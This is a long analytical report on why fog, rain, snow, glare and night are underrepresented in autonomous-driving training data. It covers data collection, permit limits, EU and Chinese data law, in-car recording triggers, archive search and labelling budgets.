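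*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) tests object detectors on a dataset that treats low sun as a separate condition. Their group planned the dataset by condition. It covers four kinds of route, each in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and darkness, plus one route in good light, for a total of 25 combinations. The five cameras recorded for about 6.8 hours in all, and almost a third of that showed the car on its way to or from the route. The rest averages 11 minutes per combination. Planning can therefore cover many conditions with little driving, but 11 minutes of fog on a highway probably captures only one instance of fog. The recording time also excludes the days spent waiting for the right weather.

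| Dataset | Conditions sought | Recording effort | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Daytime, good or medium weather | Several months, 50 cities | 5,000 finely and 20,000 coarsely labelled images |
| DENSE | Fog, snow, rain | Over 10,000 km | 12,000 road samples and 1,500 from a fog chamber |
| ACDC | Fog, night, rain, snow | Several days of video, with each route repeated in clear weather | 4,006 labelled images |
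| FRED | Flooded roads | Five sites, about nine minutes of published data | About 5,340 samples |
| Gohari and colleagues | Fog, rain, snow, low sun, darkness | About 6.8 hours | 156,345 images after thinning, 750 of them labelled by hand |

The datasets in the table come from Europe, Australia and the United States. IDD-AW adds 5,000 hand-picked images of Indian roads in rain, fog, low light and snow. Each comes with a near-infrared image that was taken at the same moment and shows more detail.

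### Fog chambers

The 1,500 indoor samples in the DENSE data come from a fog chamber, a closed hall that operators fill with water droplets until the visibility reaches a chosen value. The French public institute Cerema hosted the measurements. For a separate benchmark, the DENSE researchers set up four scenes modelled on a pedestrian zone, a residential area, a construction site and a highway. They recorded each one in day and night lighting, in clear air, light rain, heavy rain and 17 levels of fog. With ten samples of every combination, that gives

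4 × 2 × 20 × 10 = 1,600 samples

Visibility in the fog ranged from 20 to 100 m in steps of 5 m, so the attenuation coefficient β ranged from about 0.15 down to 0.03 per metre. Even the thinnest of this fog is thicker than the *SynFog* example of dense fog, and few crews would want to drive in the thickest.

A fog chamber is well suited to testing because the scene stays the same while the fog thickens, so researchers can find the visibility at which a model stops recognising a pedestrian. It is less useful for training, since all 1,600 samples show the same four scenes and the chamber has no distant background for the fog to obscure. Waymo uses similar methods for winter, with a snow chamber and closed test courses where its cars lose traction on ice.

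Trains run to a timetable in nearly all weathers and pass the same places every day, so a camera on a train in regular service could record matching clear and foggy scenes without special trips. Public rail datasets haven't yet been collected this way. OSDaR23, a dataset for driverless trains that Tagiew and colleagues published in 2023, contains 45 sequences of camera, lidar and radar data, all recorded in Hamburg in September 2021, so it includes no snow or winter fog.

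### Weather limits in permits

Most companies that run driverless vehicles in California are allowed to do so only in certain weather. The California DMV (2026) publishes the conditions for most permit holders. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) gives the conditions that the DMV approved for the company in November 2025. In the table, "deployment" means public use rather than testing.

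| Company | Type of permit | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMo | Driverless testing | Clear weather and "light inclement weather conditions, including light rain and fog" |
| Tensor | Driverless testing | "Mild and clear conditions, as well as light precipitation" |
| WeRide | Driverless testing, daytime only | Clear or cloudy weather and light rain |
| Nuro | Driverless testing and deployment | Dry or wet roads, light rain, "light to moderate fog" |
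| Mercedes-Benz | Deployment, daytime only | Excludes flooded highways, snowstorms, and heavy smoke, dust or fog |
| Waymo | Deployment | "All rain, fog, and other conditions", but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |

None of these entries gives a visibility in metres, so an outsider can't tell where "moderate" fog ends. A California DMV announcement also rules out operating the Mercedes-Benz system in heavy rain or any other weather found to affect its performance.

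A driverless car that has to stay out of heavy fog records none, and without such recordings its maker will find it hard to show that the limit can be lifted. In California, a company can still collect them if it has a permit for testing with a safety driver, which allows it to test on any public road. In October 2026, 26 companies had one. But passengers pay for the trips on which a driverless taxi records permitted weather, while the company has to pay for the car and a driver to record excluded weather. This raises the collection cost per scene for conditions that are often expensive already.

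Minimum test distances do little to increase driving in low visibility. California's April 2026 rules require 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for light vehicles, along with a structured safety case (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If visibility were low for 0.5 percent of those miles, a company would finish a phase with 250 low-visibility miles, perhaps from a few mornings.

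Waymo's permits suggest that the loop matters less when a fleet encounters the condition locally. The California DMV's first approval of its commercial service, in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, covered rain and light fog. By March 2025, when Waymo's cars had spent years driving in San Francisco's fog, the California DMV (2025) listed "All rain, fog, and other conditions" for the company. Waymo had to travel to find snow, which its California permit still did not cover in August 2026, 14 years after the first trip to Tahoe. Snow may also be a harder problem, because it covers lane markings and makes roads slippery, so the permits alone can't show how much of the delay comes from missing data.

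### Robotaxis in late 2026

A company with a permit to drive in all rain may still pause its cars in a storm. Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 18 November 2026 after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Five days later it paused its whole Bay Area service ahead of forecast heavy storms and very high tides, ABC News reported. In May it had stopped in Atlanta because of flooding, and in Dallas and Houston because of severe weather, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*.

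Stopping was safe, but it also kept hundreds of cameras away from flooded streets, scenes that training sets lack. The cars that got stuck presumably recorded the water in front of them, but a company that stops its cars earlier next time will collect even less flood footage unless it sends out cars with drivers.

Public driverless rides remain largely untested in snow. Waymo opened them in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its service to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. The winter of 2026–27 is the first in which the public can ride without a driver in Denver, and TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* calls it an open question whether the software can handle the snow there. Waymo's cars were already collecting data in Minneapolis in January 2026, the Minnesota Star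 Tribune (2026) reported. Europe is further behind, and TNW notes that no approval there yet covers a Bavarian winter.

### Customers' cars

Customers drive their cars in nearly all weather. They commute before sunrise, drive home in the rain and live in places where no robotaxi company has a depot. If a million customers' cars each drove for an hour a day and encountered fog 0.5 percent of that time, they would drive through fog for 5,000 hours a day. At the same rate, a hundred test vehicles driving eight hours a day each would drive through fog for four hours.

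These cars also avoid the loop that permits create. The automated system that Mercedes-Benz sells in California can't be used in heavy fog, but the owner can drive on manually. The car's cameras can still record the road, and Mercedes-Benz doesn't have to pay a driver.

Uploading the footage from the car is harder. If a car has eight cameras that each produce a compressed stream of 5 megabits a second, an hour of driving produces 18 gigabytes. With an upload allowance of 100 megabytes a day, the carmaker would receive 20 seconds of that hour. Software in the car therefore has to select which seconds to keep, and it may miss fog because, like the perception model, it was trained on too few examples of it.

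A customer's car also usually has fewer and cheaper sensors than a test vehicle, and often no lidar, and its cameras have different positions and lenses. Images from such a car may therefore cause their own domain shift when used to train a robotaxi's model. Without lidar, it is also harder to check how far away a half-hidden object was, which matters most in fog. The images are most useful to a carmaker when the model will run on the same kind of car. Even then, the carmaker needs the owner's consent or another legal ground to collect them.

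## Privacy and data-export law for road footage

Most recording drives in the European Union fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because the cameras record people in the street. China also restricts the export of road footage on security grounds. These rules are the same in all weather, unlike the weather limits in driving permits. They can still affect rare footage more, because a team that has to delete a foggy recording, or can't share it, will struggle to replace it.

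### What the GDPR requires of a recording drive

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, so a recording can qualify without containing names. Training recordings may count as personal data if faces or number plates are recognisable, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of guidance from the data protection authority of Lower Saxony, the German state where Volkswagen has its headquarters.

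A company that records such footage needs a legal basis. A crew cannot ask every pedestrian it passes for consent, so companies usually rely on "legitimate interest" under Article 6(1)(f). The company must have a genuine interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests of the people filmed must not outweigh its own. Lower Saxony's authority accepts this basis in principle and counts it in a company's favour that the recordings are not meant to identify anyone.

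According to its privacy notice, *Datenschutzhinweise Entwicklungsfahrten*, last revised in July 2026, the German vehicle engineering company IAV, for example, uses legitimate interest as the legal basis for its camera drives and gives access only to employees who need it. Service providers that process the footage for IAV sign a contract binding them to its instructions. IAV keeps recordings for as long as its projects or product liability require, then anonymises or deletes them.

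People in the footage have the right to object for reasons specific to their situation, but they will find it hard to use. IAV doesn't identify the people it films and says it couldn't, so under Article 11 of the GDPR it has to act on a request only if the person supplies enough information to find the recording, such as the exact time and place. Someone who never noticed the car can't supply this, and the usual warning is a sign on the vehicle, which is hardest to read in fog or at night.

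The rules are much lighter for a car that keeps no video. The data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg, another German state, inspected an automated driving system at Mercedes-Benz and discussed it in its report for 2022. According to Pinsent Masons' *GDPR guidance for automated driving systems provided in Germany*, the authority doubted that the GDPR applies at all if the car immediately converts its video into metadata and irreversibly deletes the original. It expected to judge cars that rely on cameras alone more strictly, especially if the maker had left out other sensors to save money. A car that deletes its video at once contributes nothing to a training set, so the lighter rules make it easier to operate automated cars but not to collect training data.

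National law adds further differences. Talus (2025) wrote *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment* as chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities. She notes that countries have their own specific requirements for cameras in cars, which makes full consistency harder to reach. A team that crosses a border to film fog may have to check its procedures again.

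### The Volkswagen fine

In 2019, Austrian police stopped a Volkswagen test car near Salzburg after noticing unusual attachments, which turned out to be cameras. The car was being used to test and train a driver-assistance system meant to prevent accidents, and it recorded the surrounding traffic partly for error analysis. In 2022, Lower Saxony's data-protection authority fined Volkswagen €1.1 million.

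LfD Niedersachsen's *1,1 Millionen Euro Bußgeld gegen Volkswagen* (2022) lists four breaches, each of low severity:

| GDPR article | What was missing |
|---|---|
| 13, information | Magnetic signs with a camera symbol, saying who was recording, for what purpose and how long the data would be kept |
| 28, processors | A data-processing contract with the company that carried out the drives |
| 35, impact assessment | An assessment, before the drives began, of the risks to people and how to limit them |
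| 30, records | A description of the technical and organisational safeguards in Volkswagen's register of processing activities |

Volkswagen had left off the signs by mistake. It cooperated with the authority, corrected the faults at once and accepted the fine. Because the data had crossed borders, the authority consulted its counterparts in other European countries before issuing the decision.

Barbara Thiel, who headed the authority, said it had no objection to the research drives themselves or to the collection and further processing of personal data they involved. The authority gave weight to the drives' purpose of making roads safer. The case is therefore poor evidence that the GDPR forbids drives that record footage, because the same drive would have been lawful with signs on the car and complete paperwork.

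The Volkswagen case is better evidence that mistakes are expensive. The fine would have paid for 11,000 hours of driving at the illustrative $100 per recorded hour used earlier, counting a euro as a dollar. Volkswagen can afford that, but a smaller company hearing of the case might decide not to record at all, or might hire lawyers before any drivers.

### Real faces or blurred ones

A company could avoid many of these duties by blurring every face and plate beyond recognition, but Lower Saxony's guidance opposes this for training data. According to Fox Rothschild's summary, training data must show situations as a car would really encounter them, and pixelated images would not train the system properly. The summary includes no measurements to support this. This matters legally because a company can rely on legitimate interest only for data it needs. If models trained on blurred images performed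 just as well, it would be harder to justify keeping the real faces.

Some geometry gives an idea of how much of the image is at stake. An object of width w at distance d covers about

s = f·w/d

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. Take f = 2,000 and a face 15 cm wide. The face is 32 pixels wide at about 9 m and only 6 pixels wide at 50 m. China's anonymisation standard, which section 5.6.2.1 of GB/T 44464-2024 sets out, requires blurring only for faces of at least 32 pixels on the shortest side, and only if more than half of the face is visible and the eyes, nose or mouth are clear. For plates the limit is 16 pixels, which a plate 14 cm high reaches at about 17 m. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *行稳致远*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, describe both rules.

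Blurring to this standard would therefore change only people and cars close to the camera. Even for a nearby pedestrian 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide, a face 15 cm by 20 cm fills less than 4 percent of the box drawn around the person, and blurring it leaves the clothes, limbs and outline unchanged. The most important pedestrians for training a model on fog are the faint ones 50 or 100 m away, who have no recognisable face to blur. Blurring would probably make the footage only slightly less useful for training models to locate people in fog.

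Blurring faces may do more harm to other tasks, such as judging whether a pedestrian has seen the car, which depends on seeing which way the face is turned. If every nearby person in the training images has a blurred head, the model may also come to rely on the blur as a cue. Because the blur is absent on a real road, the privacy software would have created a domain shift. A fair test would be to train one model on the original images and another on blurred copies, then score both on unblurred images, separately for each condition and distance.

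Bad weather also makes blurring less reliable. The software that finds the faces to blur is another trained model, and its training set probably has few rainy or dark images. If it misses a face on a wet street at night, the recording remains personal data. The team can then pay someone to check the images, which makes them more expensive to anonymise than clear ones, or lower the software's detection threshold, which makes it blur more things that aren't faces.

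### Article 88c and the EU's dispute over AI training

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a provision on AI training to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The new Article 88c would have stated that companies may process personal data to train AI on the basis of legitimate interest, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it. The law firm Noerr welcomed the article in its commentary *Digital Omnibus* (2026) as a way to reduce legal uncertainty.

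Agence Europe (2026) reported that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the idea in February 2026, provided it came with safeguards. But the member states explicitly opposed the article in their compromise text of 15 April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Noerr writes that by 10 June the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, had moved a weaker version into a recital, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles of an EU law.

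On 21 October, six months after the article was "definitively" removed, the Council agreed a negotiating position that restores it as Article 88bis, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The article covers both developing and operating an AI system and does not require consent, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Companies must still weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who keep the right to object.

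None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, which it must do before it can negotiate with the Council. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still in strong disagreement in early October. Accounts of the Council's vote also differ. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, while the campaign group noyb counts Germany among the supporters.

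For recording drives, Article 88bis would mostly confirm what companies already do. IAV relies on legitimate interest today, and Lower Saxony's authority accepted the drives in the Volkswagen case. The article would make a successful legal challenge less likely, but all four of Volkswagen's breaches would still have been breaches, because the duties to inform people, sign contracts and assess risks would remain.

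Three other parts of the Council's position could matter more to a team that wants rare footage:

- **Sharing.** A new Article 25a would treat pseudonymised data, in which a code or other substitute replaces whatever identifies a person, as non-personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it. If a carmaker replaced faces and plates in its foggy footage and kept the originals, a university might be able to use the altered copy outside the GDPR. A contractor working on the carmaker's behalf would still fall under it. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, notes that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data, so much would depend on how authorities interpret the new article.
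- **Sensitive data.** Health data and other special categories could remain in training data only as an incidental residue. A company that found them would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A street recording might show someone entering a clinic, and nobody has yet tested how far a company would have to search for such scenes.
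- **Customers' cars.** The Council would keep the rule that reading data from a user's device generally requires consent, with some exceptions. If a connected car counts as such a device, a carmaker would still need the owner's consent to fetch a foggy recording from it, whatever Article 88bis allows afterwards.

### The privacy case

noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that Article 88bis would in effect presume that companies' interests prevail whenever they use personal data "in the context of AI". It would reach people who were never customers of an AI company, and data they entered decades ago for other reasons. In noyb's view the safeguards that the Council added are empty, because the right to object and the duty to take protective measures would apply anyway.

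noyb is mainly concerned with chats and social media, but part of its argument is stronger for road footage. A person can close an account with an online service, while a pedestrian has no practical way to avoid every camera car. A single recording reveals little about most people in it. A fleet that drives the same streets every day could reveal much more, since each image has a time and a place, and face recognition applied later could link the images into a record of someone's movements. A company that keeps its footage for years cannot promise what future owners, hackers or governments will do with it.

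The same argument is weaker for a team that records fog on a country road, blurs the few faces close to the camera and keeps only the selected frames. The public benefit is also easier to show for this footage than for most AI training, as the authority in Lower Saxony recognised. A rule could reasonably treat the two cases differently, but the basic permission in Article 88bis does not, so any difference would depend on the weighing of interests in each case.

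### China's rules for storage and export

China regulates road footage as a matter of national security as well as privacy. Its automotive data rules, in force since 1 October 2021, define "important data" as data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the public interest or individuals' rights. According to Osborne Clarke's *China issues new rules on data protection in the auto industry* (2021), this includes video from outside the car that contains faces or number plates. Companies must store important data in China and pass a government security review before sending any of it abroad. The rules also favour processing data inside the vehicle and limiting a camera's coverage and resolution to what its function needs.

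The 2021 rules left companies unsure what else counted as important data. On 3 February 2026, eight government departments published guidelines with numerical thresholds. The guidelines specifically cover training data for automated driving and real-world images from outside the vehicle, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The table draws on *「自動車データ越境セキュリティガイドライン（2026年版）」および「個人情報越境認証弁法」など法規定の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. Data that meets any one condition in the table counts as important.

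| Condition | Training datasets | Outside images and labelled test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vehicles that collected the data in China | 100,000 or more | 100,000 or more |
| Original video, or data generated from it | 2,000 hours or more | 2,000 hours or more |
| Original images, or data generated from them | 10 million or more | 10 million or more |
| Shortest side of a real face | No separate limit | 32 pixels or more |
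| Shortest side of a real number plate | No separate limit | 16 pixels or more |
| Military sites, county-level or higher government offices, police at an accident | Any amount | Any amount |

Two of these conditions could affect rare footage most. The 2,000-hour limit applies to original video and to data generated from it. At the rates assumed earlier, collecting 5,000 foggy scenes takes nearly 6,000 hours of ordinary driving, while 5,000 night scenes take less than 100. The wording allows regulators to count either the whole archive that a company searched or only the extracted clips. If they count the archive, a foggy dataset would become important data long before a night dataset of the same size, but counting only the clips removes that difference. A team that drove only when fog was forecast would stay under the limit more easily.

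The condition on accidents has no minimum amount, so even ten seconds of footage showing police at a crash in fog counts as important data. Crashes are among the edge cases developers most want to study.

The image limit affects nearly every fleet operator. A car with eight cameras recording ten frames a second produces 288,000 frames an hour. If each frame counted as an image, the car would pass 10 million in about 35 hours.

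### Export approval and the pooling of rare scenes

China's guidelines treat automotive data as exported if they are sent abroad or if someone abroad can access them on a server in China, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*. An engineer in Munich who opens a foggy clip stored in Shanghai therefore needs the same approval as one who downloads it. The guidelines also forbid companies from splitting a dataset to avoid the review.

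Footage with coordinates or lidar point clouds can serve as mapping data, so the company must obtain a separate approval or map review before it applies for the security assessment. Duan and his colleagues at Han Kun say that few exports take this route, and that generally only companies with a surveying licence may collect and process such data, usually within China. Since recording cars normally log their position, much of their original footage probably stays in the country.

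In *China's New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines*, Huld expects foreign carmakers to hold important data in most cases and calls compliance burdensome and costly. The guidelines do relax some requirements. For example, personal data no longer count as important just because they cover more than 100,000 people, according to DLA Piper.

A company that operates in several countries loses variety when it can't combine its recordings from them. In the earlier example, 1,000 frames from 50 unrelated fogs counted as about 55 independent frames. If the company is allowed to use only ten of those fogs, 1,000 frames count as about 11. A clear-weather dataset loses variety too, but the company can replace what it lost within days by recording at home.

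The company could avoid exporting Chinese footage by bringing foreign footage into China and training there. The guidelines exempt data from abroad that a company processes in China and sends out again, provided it adds no Chinese personal or important data. But the company would lose the exemption if it combined the footage with Chinese scenes, and European footage of recognisable people would first have to meet the GDPR's transfer rules. Geopolitechs reports that China and the EU have agreed to set up a working group on automotive data, although their talks so far have covered only non-personal data.

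The company could instead train one model on the Chinese scenes and export only its parameters. These contain no images in the ordinary sense, but JETRO's list includes the parameters of driving algorithms, which count as important data if, for example, they could affect national technological security or the industry's competitiveness. Duan and colleagues note that the guidelines give no measure for this condition, so a company has to argue each case. The rule does not cover an algorithm installed in a car if nobody can extract it. The company could also simulate fog on foreign images, which avoids the export but has its own limits.

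### How much of the gap the law explains

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights over the data that larger businesses hold about them, but does not require those businesses to have a legal basis for collecting it. Illinois has a strict biometric data law that excludes photographs but can apply when software scans the geometry of a face. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of sensitive personal data, including biometric identifiers and precise locations, to China and a few other countries.

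Geography and recording plans explain the missing weather in Waymo's and Cityscapes' footage better than European privacy law does. Waymo recorded little snow even under American law, because it had started in mild cities. In Europe, Cityscapes left out bad weather by choice, while the DENSE project recorded heavy fog and snow. This comparison is loose because companies publish little of what they hold.

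Retention limits have a clearer effect on rare footage. At the frequencies assumed earlier, a deleted foggy scene costs 60 times as much to replace as a deleted night scene. Deletion also removes scenes that nobody has found yet. A team may only discover in the fourth year of a project that its model fails on wet roads at night, when it may already have deleted the first year's recordings. Fog varies so much from one winter to the next that losing the footage from a single foggy winter can matter. IAV anonymises footage that remains usable in that form, so it does not have to delete it. The cost of retention limits therefore depends largely on how well blurred images work for training.

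Fixed compliance costs affect rare weather mainly because small research groups, which have less money to absorb them, produce many of the public datasets that show it. If a team with $100,000 spends $20,000 on the impact assessment, contracts and signs, it has 20 percent less to spend on driving and so collects 20 percent fewer scenes, whether it is looking for fog or for night. The same $20,000 would be negligible for a company with a budget of $100 million. A group that drives in three countries may also pay part of the cost three times, while a robotaxi company spreads it over every trip its cars make.

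## Which recordings are chosen for labelling

A single test vehicle can produce terabytes of data an hour, according to *SMc2f* (2026), a paper on searching driving logs. Even a team that may lawfully keep its footage can afford to label only a small part of it. Software in the vehicle selects what to store or upload, a search program finds candidates in the archive, people review them, and the budget limits how many go to the annotators. Most of these choices target unusual events, so they capture unusual weather largely by chance.

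### What a car keeps

Customers' cars keep very little of the video they record. BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data* describes a programme that began in Germany in April 2026. If the driver has agreed, the car saves up to 120 seconds of video around a trigger event and continuously overwrites everything else. BMW's examples of triggers are a warning or intervention by the emergency brake assistant, a near miss, and an obstacle such as a lost object or a wild animal. Volkswagen Group has a similar programme, whose triggers are the emergency braking assistant, full braking by the driver and sudden swerves. Both companies also collect data on weather and light, but neither lists fog, rain or low sun as a trigger.

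A drive through fog therefore usually leaves no video unless something goes wrong. In the earlier example, a million customers' cars drove through fog for a total of 5,000 hours a day. If a car has one trigger event per 100 hours, whether in fog or clear weather, those 5,000 hours produce 50 clips, or at most 100 minutes of video.

Some triggers also depend on the perception model that the footage is supposed to improve. A car that fails to detect a deer in fog won't record it as an obstacle. Volkswagen's trigger for full braking by the driver works even if only the driver saw the deer. BMW also uses the car's position to avoid recording the same place twice. If that rule ignores the weather, a clear recording of a junction could prevent a later one in fog.

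*From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes three types of trigger that evaluate each moment on its own. Rule-based triggers apply thresholds to raw signals, such as braking force. Semantic triggers respond to things a model detects in the image. Error-based triggers fire when behaviour differs from the software's predictions. In shadow mode, for example, a driving program runs without controlling the car, and the car records moments when the driver acts differently from the program. A driver who slows down early because of fog might set off such a trigger.

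Recording bad weather on purpose would be technically simple. For example, a car could save ten seconds of data every few minutes while its rear fog lamp is on. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) describes a system that turns a plain-language request into a trigger configuration and sends it to the vehicle. The law may be a bigger obstacle. BMW justifies its recordings partly by limiting them to safety-relevant situations, and an uneventful drive in fog is less clearly safety-relevant than a near miss.

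### Searching the archive

A company that stores whole drives can choose later which parts to label, but it needs more storage. Engineers traditionally write each search for these parts by hand, for instance to find every moment when a cyclist comes within two metres of the car. The search runs over auto-labels, the boxes and tracks that a model has produced for the objects in a recording. In RefAV, an approach that *SMc2f* sets out to improve, a language model writes the search instead. It turns a description in ordinary language into a short Python program built from ready-made functions.

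A track records where an object was and how it moved, so a search over tracks alone can't find glare or a wet road. Tracks also contain errors, and *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) lists missing detections, tracks that break into fragments and objects that swap identities. Its system therefore adds functions that use a vision-language model to check the images.

To find recordings of particular weather, a program has to search the images or other sensor data. CLIP, for example, can rank an archive by how closely each image matches the phrase "dense fog". A team can also train a classifier, but early ones were weak. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports an average accuracy of about 50 to 60 percent for image classifiers across weather and scene types. Current models probably do better.

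Even a good classifier returns mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose an archive of a million images contains 5,000 foggy ones, and the classifier finds 80 percent of them while mistaking 2 percent of the others for fog. It returns 4,000 foggy images and 19,900 false alarms, so only 17 percent of the results show fog. At two seconds an image, a reviewer could sort them in about 13 hours. Pixel-level labelling takes far longer, so a team can set a low threshold and accept the extra false alarms. The 1,000 foggy images that the classifier missed are a bigger problem, because nobody will look at them.

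Mao and colleagues searched written descriptions of scenes instead. Their program used a language model to extract elements such as road conditions and objects, and gave each element e a rarity score:

r(e) = log((N + α) / (nₑ + α))

N is the number of images, nₑ is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that keeps the score finite. An element found in 200 of 200,000 images scores about 6.9, and one found in half of them scores 0.7. The program added up each image's scores and corrected for long lists of objects. The researchers took about 2,500 of the highest-scoring images and cut them to 1,000 by hand. This method can find fog or a wet road only if the image's description mentions it.

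### Waymo's search of 6.4 million miles

Waymo has published figures for each step of the WOD-E2E search. Xu and colleagues started with 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. They applied rules to auto-labels for objects, tracks, maps and predicted movements, and used Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, to look for particular rare objects. This automated search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. Human reviewers accepted about 30 percent of those, leaving roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03 percent of the total.

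The search sorted recordings into eleven categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, foreign object debris, special vehicles, a "spotlight" group of hand-picked scenes, and others. None is for weather, which appears only in the criteria for other categories. For example, the pedestrian category includes people who are hard to see because of the weather, and a flooded road counts as debris. An hour of uneventful driving in dense fog would probably not qualify. The 0.03 percent therefore measures how rare hard situations are, as Waymo defines them, and can't be used to estimate how rare fog is.

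The figures also show how many of the search results were useful, but not how many useful scenes the search missed. To estimate that, reviewers would have to check a random sample of the 6,384,124 miles it rejected. If they checked 10,000 independent miles and found nothing useful, then by the rule of three, up to 0.03 percent of the rejected miles could still be useful. That is about 1,900 miles, almost as many as the reviewers accepted.

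In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) included weather and light in their definition of rarity. For their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, they recorded in and around Karlsruhe and other parts of south-western Germany for two years, then selected footage showing adverse weather, road closures and accidents, among other things. They also compared their scenes with nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, and treated anything outside its most common 80 percent as rare. Night scenes therefore counted as rare, because about 88 percent of nuScenes was recorded by day, although driving at night is common.

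### How the labelling budget changes a dataset

BDD100K contains 100,000 videos of 40 seconds each, uploaded by tens of thousands of American drivers, with about as many from night as from day. Annotators drew boxes on one frame from each video, but only 10,000 images have pixel-level labels, which cost far more. Night images make up 40 percent of the images with boxes, but only 3 percent of those with pixel-level labels, as mentioned earlier. Sakaridis and colleagues counted 345 night images and 23 images with fog among the 10,000.

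Yu and colleagues describe the 10,000 clips as a random sample of the whole dataset, which is hard to reconcile with so few night images. If 40 percent of the images in the collection were taken at night, a random sample would contain about 4,000 of them, give or take 100. Most of the night images must have been left out for some reason other than chance. The team may have avoided dark frames because they are hard to label, but that is a guess. Chance could explain the 23 foggy images, since 0.23 percent is a plausible share for ordinary driving.

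For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues compared the adverse images with pixel-level labels in seven earlier datasets:

| Dataset | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All adverse images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Driving | 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 101 |
| Foggy Zurich | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Nighttime Driving | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Dark Zurich | 0 | 201 | 0 | 0 | 201 |
| Raincouver | 0 | 95 | 326 | 0 | 326 |
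| WildDash | 10 | 13 | 13 | 26 | 226 |
| BDD100K | 23 | 345 | 213 | 765 | 1,346 |
| ACDC | 1,000 | 1,006 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,006 |

Together, the seven earlier sets had 174 foggy images. ACDC added 1,000, but only 400 of these are for training, with 100 reserved for validation and 500 for testing. Some sets are also less useful than their image counts suggest. Sakaridis and colleagues found severe errors in BDD100K's labels for images taken in adverse conditions, and Raincouver distinguishes only three classes.

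The comparison has no column for glare or wet roads. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey that checks driving datasets for both, finds that few document them explicitly. Some of the other datasets surely contain such images, but without tags, developers can't select those images for training or test a model on them separately.

Several newer datasets cover these conditions. *FogDrive* (2026) used a driving simulator to generate the same scenes in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. DriveWeather, from *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (2025), adds artificial weather to driving images so that models can learn to remove it.

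| Dataset | Images | Conditions | Extent | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E, 2025 | Real | Hard situations in any weather | 4,021 segments | Situation type and, for some, ratings of possible paths |
| DriveWeather, 2025 | Synthetic weather | Dense fog, rain, puddles, lens droplets, glare | Five strengths of each condition | Matching image without the added weather |
| KITScenes LongTail, 2026 | Real | Adverse weather, night, roadworks, accidents | 1,000 scenarios of 9 seconds | Driving instructions and reference paths |
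| FogDrive, 2026 | Synthetic | Three densities of fog, by day and night | About 133,000 frames | Class and depth of each pixel, boxes |

Among these four, only FogDrive has a class label for every pixel, and the simulator generates those labels. Gohari and colleagues' dataset has only bounding boxes. The new datasets with real images are mostly for object detection or path planning, so they do little to relieve the shortage of pixel-labelled real images of adverse conditions.

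### Uniform sampling, quotas and active learning

A team that can pay for 3,000 labelled images has to choose which frames to label. Uniform sampling, such as taking every hundredth frame, keeps each condition at roughly its share of the archive. If fog makes up 0.5 percent of the frames, the team gets about 15 foggy images.

A quota sets in advance how many images of each condition to label. ACDC set about 1,000 per condition, and Sakaridis and colleagues picked them by hand, aiming for complex and varied scenes. Quotas become expensive when they cover combinations of conditions. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light and four types of road make 48 combinations. At 1,000 images each, that would require 48,000 labelled images, more than nine times the number of finely labelled images in Cityscapes.

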